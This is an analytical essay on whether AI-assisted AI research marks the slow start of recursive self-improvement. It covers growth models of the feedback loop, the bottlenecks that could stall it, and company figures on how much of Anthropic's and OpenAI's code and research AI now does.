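# Is AI-assisted AI research the slow start of a self-reinforcing feedback loop?

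## What it would mean to be in the early phase of a feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the idea that AI systems can help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The mathematician Irving John Good argued for it in the 1960s, when no machine could do any of this work. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. Informed people disagree about whether the loop Good described has begun.

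Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks the feedback loop has started, in a weak sense. He wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that no AI system was yet rewriting its own code unaided. He expects the change to start without a dramatic moment, while people are in control and daily life still seems normal. Fortune (2026) contrasted him with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts an unmistakable break.

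The forecaster Linch goes much further in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026), placing the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of RSI, which Linch defines as autonomous, runaway acceleration of AI research. Linch's main evidence is a November 2026 study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's help. But the evidence fits Linch's definition badly, because METR reports that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people and that little of the work is fully autonomous (quoted at length in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

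Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists on the other side, call AI a "normal technology". They mean that it is something like electricity, which was transformative but slow to change the economy because organisations take decades to rearrange themselves around such a technology. Their position leaves room for the loop, though readers often take them to deny that it exists. In a keynote lecture printed as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan granted that a company might achieve RSI in the laboratory. He held to his framework only "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave RSI as an example. He denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That is mostly a claim about the economy, and it could be true even if AI research were speeding up a great deal.

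Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) that models are becoming central to their own development, but that friction cancels much of the gain, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes a similar view and estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

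### Good's argument and the step it skips

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

The last step of Good's argument doesn't follow, because each machine could design a better one but take longer to do it. Suppose that each generation of AI does design work twice as fast as the one before, and that the first needs 12 months to produce its successor. If every new generation takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the waits shrink from 12 months to 9, then to just under 7. Infinitely many generations would take only 48 months in total, which is an explosion in the mathematical sense.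 If every generation instead takes three times as much work, the waits lengthen to 18 months and then 27. Good's premise holds in both cases, because the machines keep designing better machines, but in the second case progress slows down.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 spelled out a "proportionality thesis" that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion has to defend this thesis and also address how fast the improvement would happen. In 2013 Yudkowsky, who did most to popularise the term RSI, framed the question in terms of returns, asking how much new thinking power results from using a unit of it to make better minds.

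Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort because ideas become harder to find. They conclude that Good's intelligence explosion may not happen for that reason, or because some input other than intelligence runs short. Linch believes the loop is running but accepts both points, and remarks that physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

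### How companies make a frontier model

Whether AI research resembles the shrinking waits or the lengthening ones depends on what the work consists of. Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, begins with ideas for changing the network's structure, the mix of training data, or the training procedure. Engineers code an idea and test it on a small model, because a full-sized trial would cost too much. They check, for instance, whether the small model predicts text more accurately. These trials use up experimental compute.

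The ideas that survive go into the main training run, in which a data centre adjusts the network's internal numbers using an enormous body of text. This takes most of the training compute, and engineers have to keep the run from crashing. The company then trains the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success according to a scoring rule. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes where such tasks come from. A specialist firm might hire an expert in corporate buyouts to build a simulated office with documents and spreadsheets, along with criteria for success. AI companies buy these environments by the thousand. Once the new model works, the staff complete the feedback loop by using it to build the next one.

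AI enters these stages unevenly and has gone furthest in coding. It is also good at experiments with a fixed target. Lambert cites a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets AI agents run small training jobs by themselves and keep lowering a model's prediction error. Agents have begun to help build reinforcement-learning environments too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal. A better coding agent also does not by itself give a company more computing power, because the chips come from elsewhere.

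This unevenness matters because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which says that the parts of a job nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. Narayanan guesses that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of software engineering to begin with. If AI did that third instantly, the other two thirds would take as long as before, and the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast. At Anthropic, for example, engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

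How far the rule applies to AI research is disputed. Favaro and Clark argue that progress between the rare great ideas consists mostly of scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and that AI does this work well. Lambert replies, in effect, that the best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures at once, which is a different skill from lowering a single score. He also doubts that running thousands of copies would make up for this, since similar models tend to come up with similar solutions.

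### Fast growth and acceleration

People on both sides say that AI progress is "accelerating", which can mean either that the yearly gains are growing or that the growth rate itself is rising. A quantity that triples every year goes 1, 3, 9, 27, 81. Its yearly gains grow from 2 to 6 to 18 to 54, and anyone living through it would feel things speeding up, but its growth rate is constant, so it forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. The second meaning is the one that matters here. If the yearly factor rises from three to four to six, the quantity goes 1, 3, 12, 72, and the line on the chart bends upward. Economists call this super-exponential growth.

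AI progress has been compounding for years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the training needed to match the text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year on average. That is very fast, but a constant rate of improvement would not be a sign of a strengthening loop, because the rate itself would have to rise. Altman blurs this distinction in his essay when he writes both that progress will keep accelerating and that it follows one smooth exponential curve.

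Even if progress is truly accelerating, the extra speed might come from outside the loop. A company that doubles its spending on chips will probably see its models improve faster whether or not AI helped. Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that some sceptics made this objection to METR's study of Anthropic, observing that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without any growth in human labour, computing power or other inputs from outside the loop.

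### What people mean by RSI

Some of the disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun is about what the term means. Two researchers at METR compared recent uses and found at least three meanings. Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use it for any case in which a model's abilities contribute to making later models. RSI in this sense is certainly happening, but we learn little from that, since almost every technology has contributed to its own improvement, and AI researchers were using AI to improve AI long before today's tools.

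Lambert reserves the term RSI for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth. His own conditions are a little stricter, requiring that the loop run without people closing it, that each round bring a bigger improvement than the last, and that friction not wear the process down. Favaro and Clark use RSI to mean full autonomy, where a system can design and develop its own successor, and they write that Anthropic is not there yet. Because definitions differ, Altman can say that a larval RSI has arrived, and Anthropic can say a year later that RSI has not, without disagreeing about any fact. Cunningham records that Clark himself, in his newsletter that same June, distinguished a "maximalist", autonomous RSI from a "prosaic" one in which the AI companies' productivity gains begin to compound.

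Full autonomy is a loose standard. Narayanan asks what it would show if a company announced that its AI had built a successor. The system might have generated many small adjustments, tested them automatically and kept whatever worked, which researchers have done for years under the name AutoML. Or it might have replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas feed into AI. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complain that the literature's "self-" terms also lump together very different ambitions. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is supposed to be. At present the best answer is probably a company, with its staff, models and data centres.

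A feedback loop's strength, which determines the pace of progress, can also vary independently of its autonomy. Progress could slow down in a laboratory with no human researchers if the problems got harder faster than its AI got better, and it could accelerate for years in a laboratory full of people.

### Three hypotheses about the pace

The loop's strength, or gain, is how much further improvement each unit of improvement in AI produces through its effect on research. For example, a company's people and computers might add 10 points a year to some capability score without help from AI.

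- **No material loop.** With a loop gain of 0.05, those 10 points return half a point, the half point returns next to nothing, and the company advances about 10.5 points a year. Compute, money and people set the pace.
- **Damped loop.** With a gain of 0.5, the 10 points return 5, the 5 return 2.5, and so on to a total of 20. The pace doubles and then levels off.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration.** With a gain above one, every round returns more than the last, and the pace keeps rising even if the company never hires another person or buys another chip. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case.

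A damped loop can still produce a large speed-up. At a gain of 0.9, the company would advance 100 points a year, ten times its unaided pace, but it would need more people, more chips or a stronger loop to go any faster. A large speed-up is therefore weak evidence of a runaway process.

Linch holds the third hypothesis, while Lambert and Naam hold versions of the second. Narayanan is harder to place. In a comment on Anthropic's figures, he warned against assuming that delegating tasks means automating them, that automation means faster progress, and that faster progress leads to recursive self-improvement and an explosion. He added that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. That leans towards the first hypothesis, though he thinks it is too early to tell whether the same will happen at AI companies. Favaro and Clark expect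 "compounding" gains with people still choosing the direction, which fits either a damped loop or a self-sustaining one.

Calling the present a "slow start" is similarly ambiguous. The gain might already be slightly above one. At 1.02, each round is only 2 per cent bigger than the last and doubling takes 35 rounds, so a self-sustaining process could look unremarkable for a long time. Or the gain might be well below one and rising, as models take over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues favour this second reading. On their rough calculation, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself today but has been getting stronger.

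A growing speed-up can also level off. Linch reasons that a twofold speed-up this year may lead to a fourfold one and then an eightfold one. This assumes that no shortage of chips, data or good judgement gets in the way. Lambert expects such shortages and warns that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential" (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then flattens). One year's speed-up is consistent with both views.

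## Growth models: how a loop starts, fades or takes hold

So far the loop gain has been an assumption. Economists try to work out what it depends on by treating AI research as an industry that produces ideas. They ask how much research effort each new idea takes and how much research effort an improvement in AI adds. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones and add AI to it link by link.

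### The loop condition

The model tracks three quantities. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves that compute doubles A. Capabilities (C) depend on A and on how much training compute the company has. Research effort (R) combines human researchers, experimental compute and the AI systems that work on better methods into a single number.

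Research effort raises A, a higher A makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. They measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent.

A also affects its own progress directly, even when no AI does research. Old discoveries can make new ones easier by giving researchers better tools, but they also use up the easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of gains that AI researchers have already made and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

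Some made-up numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose that, through self-feedback, a 1 per cent rise in A raises its yearly improvement by 0.5 per cent. With this effect alone, the yearly improvement grows more slowly than A, so it shrinks as a percentage of A. Suppose also that, in the core loop, a 1 per cent rise in A raises capabilities by 2 per cent, each per cent of capability adds 0.25 per cent to research effort, and each per cent of effort adds 0.5 per cent to the yearly improvement. Multiplying along the loop gives 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25. With both effects, a 1 per cent rise in A therefore raises the yearly improvement by 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 per cent.

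Self-sustaining acceleration requires a total above one. The growth rate of A is the yearly improvement in A divided by A, so it rises only if the improvement grows faster than A does. If the number of people and chips stays fixed, a total of 0.75 means the growth rate falls by about 16 per cent each time A doubles, and growth gradually fades. With a total of 1.25, the growth rate rises by about 19 per cent at each doubling. A total of exactly one gives steady exponential growth, which economists call a knife-edge case because any small change in the total makes growth speed up or slow down.

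There is another way to read the same numbers. The self-feedback falls short of one by 0.5, and the core loop has to make up the shortfall. It supplies 0.25, which is half the required amount. That ratio, 0.5, is the loop gain, and it exceeds one exactly when the total does. Cunningham and colleagues split it into three factors:

loop gain = return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency

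The return to research is the effect of effort on the yearly improvement divided by the shortfall, or 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. The gain is therefore 1 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Splitting the gain into these parts shows which evidence would help. When A and research effort both grow at steady rates, the return to research is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it from historical data. They can estimate the response of capabilities to efficiency from studies of how models improve with training compute, provided that better methods and more compute help in the same way. The response of research effort to capabilities is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how AI systems differ from human researchers, which nobody understands well. In a 2026 research note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped develop the model, describe the effect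 of capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship of all.

### Why a doubled pace proves little

The same model shows what a loop gain below one does to the speed of progress. Suppose that hiring and chip purchases alone would make research effort grow at a steady rate n, and hold training compute fixed for now. AI then adds to that growth. If A grows at a rate G, more capable models make research effort grow by a further h × G, where h is the product of the two responses (0.25 × 2 = 0.5 in the example). With a return to research of p, steady growth requires

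G = p × (n + h × G)

The loop gain g is p × h, so the equation becomes G = pn + gG. Solving for G gives

G = pn / (1 − g)

Without AI's help, the growth rate would be pn. With constant elasticities, the loop therefore multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − g), which is 2 at a gain of 0.5 and 4 at a gain of 0.75. These rates are continuously compounded, so if A would have tripled every year without the loop, doubling its growth rate makes it rise ninefold every year. Growing training compute complicates the formula for A, but the loop still multiplies the growth of capabilities by 1/(1 − g).

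So a company whose progress doubles in speed, entirely because of AI, may have a loop gain of only 0.5.

The formula holds only while the outside inputs keep growing. A damped loop only amplifies that growth, so if the company stopped hiring and stopped buying chips, n would be zero and growth would gradually fade, though more slowly than without the loop. When the gain is above one, the formula gives a negative number because there is no steady growth rate.

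A damped loop takes time to settle, and until it does, it looks a lot like a self-sustaining one. Suppose that research effort and A have both been tripling every year when a loop with a gain of 0.5 switches on. With the elasticities above, the growth rate reaches 1.27 times its old value after one year, 1.5 times after two and 1.8 times after four, then slowly approaches double. Someone who measured it in the second year would find real acceleration caused by AI, even though the growth rate was going to level off.

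Uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed people up, can be large even when the loop gain is close to zero, because the gain depends on how much faster research would go if the models got a bit better again. If AI had doubled a company's research effort, but next year's model would be no more useful to the staff than this year's, the company's growth rate would jump and then sink back to its old level as the extra effort ran into harder problems.

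### Where the loop can get stuck

The standard growth model represents all research effort as one number, which implies, strangely, that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the model were right, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Radford.

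Tadepalli's model avoids this by dividing research into tasks, all of which must be done. AI progress then helps in two ways. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks. More efficient AI, as the model defines efficiency, does more work per unit of inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models.

Efficiency gains alone cannot keep research accelerating, because of Amdahl's law. If AI instantly does nine of ten equally large and equally necessary tasks, a company can move all its staff to the tenth. Research then goes ten times as fast as before, but no faster until AI takes over some of that task too. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Capability gains alone cannot keep research accelerating either. Suppose AI can do all ten tasks, but the company's chips can run only enough copies to match the output of its human staff. Research effort can then at most double,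 because learning to do more tasks spreads the same AI labour more thinly. Better efficiency raises this limit by letting the same chips run more copies.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines the outcome. In this model, people can always keep some of the work, as long as their share keeps shrinking quickly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Its model also includes the loop in which AI's earnings pay for more research. Tadepalli's model, however, leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so a loop could pass both of its tests and still stall.

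Even a huge number of AI researchers may not be able to do all their work in parallel. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before the next one can build on it. AI experiments have the same problem because some computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Trammell also shares Lambert's worry that copies of one model think alike, and suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

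The standard models have no such ceiling, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell adds a limit on how much effort a field can use at once, which better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise. If those tools improve as fast as research effort grows, the standard results hold. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it climb forever. New copies of an AI need no training period and can share all their code and experiment logs, which Trammell expects would allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. He still thinks automated research will probably lead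 to a technological explosion, but he objects to inferring this from past growth rates, which contain little information about the ceiling.

Training compute could also limit the loop. Some methods save far more compute in very large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an extreme version, in which a better method helps only if the company has enough training compute to exploit it. In that case, if compute stops growing, capabilities eventually stop growing too, however clever the AI researchers are. But past methods may have favored large runs partly because companies expected their runs to keep growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that would work well on small ones. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find methods that suit it.

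The models don't show how serious any of these bottlenecks is. Whitfill and Cunningham consider several in their note for METR and judge that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them. They say an acceleration could fade, but they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

### How delay can hide a loop

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Above one the outbreak grows, and below one it dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

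reproduction number = recursive gain × share transmitted ÷ hardening of the frontier

The recursive gain is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The share transmitted is the fraction of this benefit that reaches the next model after testing, review and training. A shortage of people to review AI's code, for example, lowers this share. Hardening is the rate at which further progress gets harder as AI improves.

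The reproduction number is essentially the loop gain. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, where hardening corresponds to how far the self-feedback falls below one. In the earlier example, the core loop supplied 0.25 against a hardening of 0.5, so the reproduction number is also 0.5. But Burtsev includes time too, because a better model can't speed up research until the company has trained, tested and released it and its researchers have put it to work.

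Imagine two otherwise identical companies, one of them slightly ahead. If the reproduction number ℛ is a little above one, the lead grows at a yearly rate of about

vσ(ℛ − 1) / (1 + vσℛτ)

where v is the speed of progress, σ is the hardening and τ is the delay in years. Take a reproduction number of 1.2, a value of 1 per year for vσ, and a delay of half a year. The formula gives 0.2 divided by 1.6, or 0.125 per year. The loop is self-amplifying, but the lead takes about five and a half years to double. With measurements as noisy as those of AI progress, it would be easy to miss for a long time.

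Buying more chips would raise v and make the lead grow faster, but however large v becomes, the growth rate can't exceed the natural logarithm of ℛ, divided by the delay. In this example the limit is about 0.36 per year, so the lead would still take almost two years to double. To raise that limit, the company would have to shorten its development cycle or strengthen the feedback.

The speed of progress therefore doesn't show whether a loop is self-amplifying. A loop just above the threshold can be slow, while a company with enough money and chips can improve its models very quickly even with a reproduction number of 0.3. In Burtsev's basic model, faster progress brings the benefits of AI sooner but also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the balance between the two stays the same. He grants that extra compute could strengthen a real loop, for instance by shortening the development cycle.

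Looking at a single company might also be misleading. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each picks up enough from the other's improvements to add 0.4. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An improvement in one company raises productivity in the other, and some of the benefit comes back. Published papers, shared software and researchers who change jobs carry improvements between companies.

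The delay also limits how explosive growth can become. In the usual equations with constant elasticities, capabilities become infinite by a definite date if the total is above one, which mathematicians call a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that this can't happen if every trip round the loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, because only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The imaginary machines that designed their successors in 12 months, then 9, then just under 7 could reach a singularity within 48 months only because their waits shrank towards zero. Real waits probably can't shrink that far, since training and testing always take some time.

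Growth can be very fast without a singularity. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but never reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also sketches a path that seems more plausible to me than either extreme.

 

Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human research. It accelerates as AI shortens each cycle of the loop, becomes exponential again at a much faster rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and then flattens near some ceiling. An elasticity above one today would be evidence of such an acceleration, but not of how long it will last.

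### Growth spurts

An acceleration might be short because AI helps with some parts of model development much more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with two processes that both use compute. Suppose each accounts for half the cost of a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost to 55 per cent, which raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Making it a hundred times cheaper raises the factor to 1.98, and no further improvement to that process can push it past 2. Early on, the feedback may be strong enough to pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration. But the unimproved process soon makes up most of the remaining cost, and the acceleration ends unless AI learns to improve that process as well.

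The part that AI improves may also have a low ceiling. Kernels, for example, are the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If they currently use 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, perfect ones would be only twice as fast. Other methods have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much further.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the branches it can reach, but a person still has to pick the higher apples. A company's harvest would rise sharply just after it bought the robot, and it would be wrong to extrapolate from the first week. But a taller robot could start another spurt, so a slowdown wouldn't show that the loop was finished either.

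Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where answers are easy to check. It's easy to tell whether a change makes a model run faster. Finding out whether a new network structure is better takes much more compute, because the advantage may appear only in a large training run.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also keep getting better at AI research without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the wider economy. The loop can run even if only the narrow capabilities feed back into research. An AI system might become very good at lowering a model's prediction error but remain mediocre at running a business, perhaps because good data on running businesses is scarce.

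Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. If each doubling of A adds less to broad capabilities than the last, the loop has to be stronger to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and would probably extend to mathematics, software and other fields where computers can check the answers. They think it could also spread further, because a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

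The choice of measure matters for the same reason. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake in every hundred tasks, then one in ten thousand, then one in a million. The average time between its mistakes rises sharply and could in principle become infinite, but that would only mean the system does those particular tasks perfectly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies this point to METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate. A model with an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

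### When a research paradigm runs out

A loop can also end because of its own progress. In Burtsev's main scenarios, every research paradigm, such as today's way of building and training neural networks, has a limit. Progress gets harder as AI approaches that limit, and the difficulty eventually outweighs any fixed amount of feedback. The reproduction number then falls below one, even if it was far above one earlier.

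Burtsev ran the model with four strengths of feedback and a six-month delay. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, halfway between today's AI and the paradigm's limit. He placed superintelligence four fifths of the way to that limit. The share of AI's benefit that reaches the next model starts at half and rises as AI improves. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from his formula.

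| Feedback | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Just enough to cross the threshold | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The dates themselves mean little, because Burtsev set the baseline of 24 years to match expert surveys from 2023 and 2025 and had no measurements to guide his choice of feedback strength. The differences between the scenarios are more informative. The weak loop never comes close to sustaining itself, yet it brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. The loop that barely crosses the threshold drops below it again well before AGI, but still cuts the wait for AGI almost in half. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes late, because the feedback keeps compounding. Two loops that look similar on the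 way to AGI can therefore diverge widely afterwards.

A new architecture or theoretical breakthrough would also raise the limit on improvement, and immediately increase the reproduction number. AI progress might then come in bursts. Each burst would fade as researchers and their AI systems exhaust one paradigm, and the next would begin when a person or an AI system finds a new one.

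## Company records of the code and research work done by AI

To estimate the loop gain, economists need to know how much more research gets done each time AI models improve. AI companies publish some relevant records, mostly as the share of work that AI does. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its merged code in May and more than 90 per cent of its code contributions in September. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "led" only 26 per cent of that work in the same September. These figures can all be true because the share depends heavily on whether it is measured against merged code, code contributions or AI R&D work.

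| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | The volume of code | Whether anyone needed it, and whether fewer lines would have done |
| Merged changes | Changes that engineers accepted into the shared codebase | Their size and importance, and the throwaway code behind experiments |
| Hours | How long AI agents run, or how much human time they save | How much an agent gets done in an hour, and whether a person would ever have spent the time |
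| Tasks | Whole pieces of work | Their difficulty, and the work that people never hand over |
| Experiments | Ideas tried out | Whether the ideas were good, and how much extra compute helped |
| Decisions | Who chooses the direction | The difference between one large choice and a thousand small ones |
| Spending | What a company pays or gives up to run the AI | Price changes and waste |

The share of work done by AI can be misleading even if it is measured perfectly. In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one participant called it a relatively useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. For example, a researcher who writes 100 lines of code a day by hand might start asking an AI for another 900 lines of charts and one-off tools. AI would then write 90 per cent of the code, but the researcher might be getting no more research done than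 before.

### Anthropic's code

Anthropic's 80 per cent figure is the share of lines of code merged into production that Claude wrote. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which also counted scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than typed by people.

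The volume of code has changed more than the share written by AI. At Anthropic, the number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. According to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, it then rose to 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says its "typical" engineer merges eight times as much code, but Kwa points out that the figure is an average over all contributors, so a few people who run many agents could have raised it. Anthropic also says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

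The number has since grown much larger. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September 2026 as in 2024. If the company counted code the same way both times, which it may not have, the volume per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or say how much of Claude's code goes into use without human edits. Anthropic also warns in the filing that outsiders have not verified several of its internal metrics.

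At this stage, Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of how much the total volume has grown. Suppose engineers still typed as much code by hand as they did in 2024, and Claude wrote the rest. With 8 times as much code in total, Claude's share would be 7/8, or 88 per cent. With 45 times as much, it would be 44/45, or 98 per cent. The share would rise by only about 10 percentage points while the total grew more than fivefold. If Claude's true share in September was only a little above 90 per cent, the code it didn't write would amount to about four times what an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers surely aren't typing that much by hand, so most of it is probably generated automatically or is Claude's work that the tracking missed.

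None of these multiples is similar to the 1.9-fold increase in Anthropic's pace of progress that METR found, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Anthropic also tracks whether Claude succeeds at the tasks engineers give it. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up from about 26 per cent six months earlier. In one such session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

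Another Claude model judges these sessions, and counts a success only if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. This rule is fairly strict, but the judge may miss the same mistakes as the model it grades, and bugs found a month later don't change the score. The success rate could also rise without any improvement in the model as engineers learn which tasks to give Claude, or fall if they hand over harder ones. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload cause short-term swings, though a rise of 50 points in six months is hard to explain that way.

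Anthropic staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code. Many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026. According to Inc. Russia's summary of Anthropic's October 2026 workforce report, the company said it had found no sign of declining code quality, but conceded that more code does not guarantee better code or more value to the business.

Estimating the time AI saves is an attractive alternative to counting lines of code, but it requires a guess about what would have happened without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task, and compared with the time people actually spent, the savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These savings apply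 only to tasks that people chose to do with AI, some of which would not have been done otherwise. In an extreme example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but no one was going to spend four years on those fixes, so the estimate doesn't measure time the company saved.

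### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also said that AI writes 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*. He dates the change to December 2025, when he thinks models went from handling about 20 per cent of typical engineering tasks to about 80 per cent. But most of what OpenAI has published is about how much its staff use AI agents.

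*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, accounted for 99.8 per cent of the output tokens that OpenAI workers generated in June 2026. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) The total includes only tokens from Codex and ChatGPT, and nothing that people wrote themselves, so the figure shows that Codex has replaced ChatGPT, not that AI does nearly all the work. The paper also reports that the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens as in November 2025. That is a real change in how people work, though it doesn't show how useful the tokens were.

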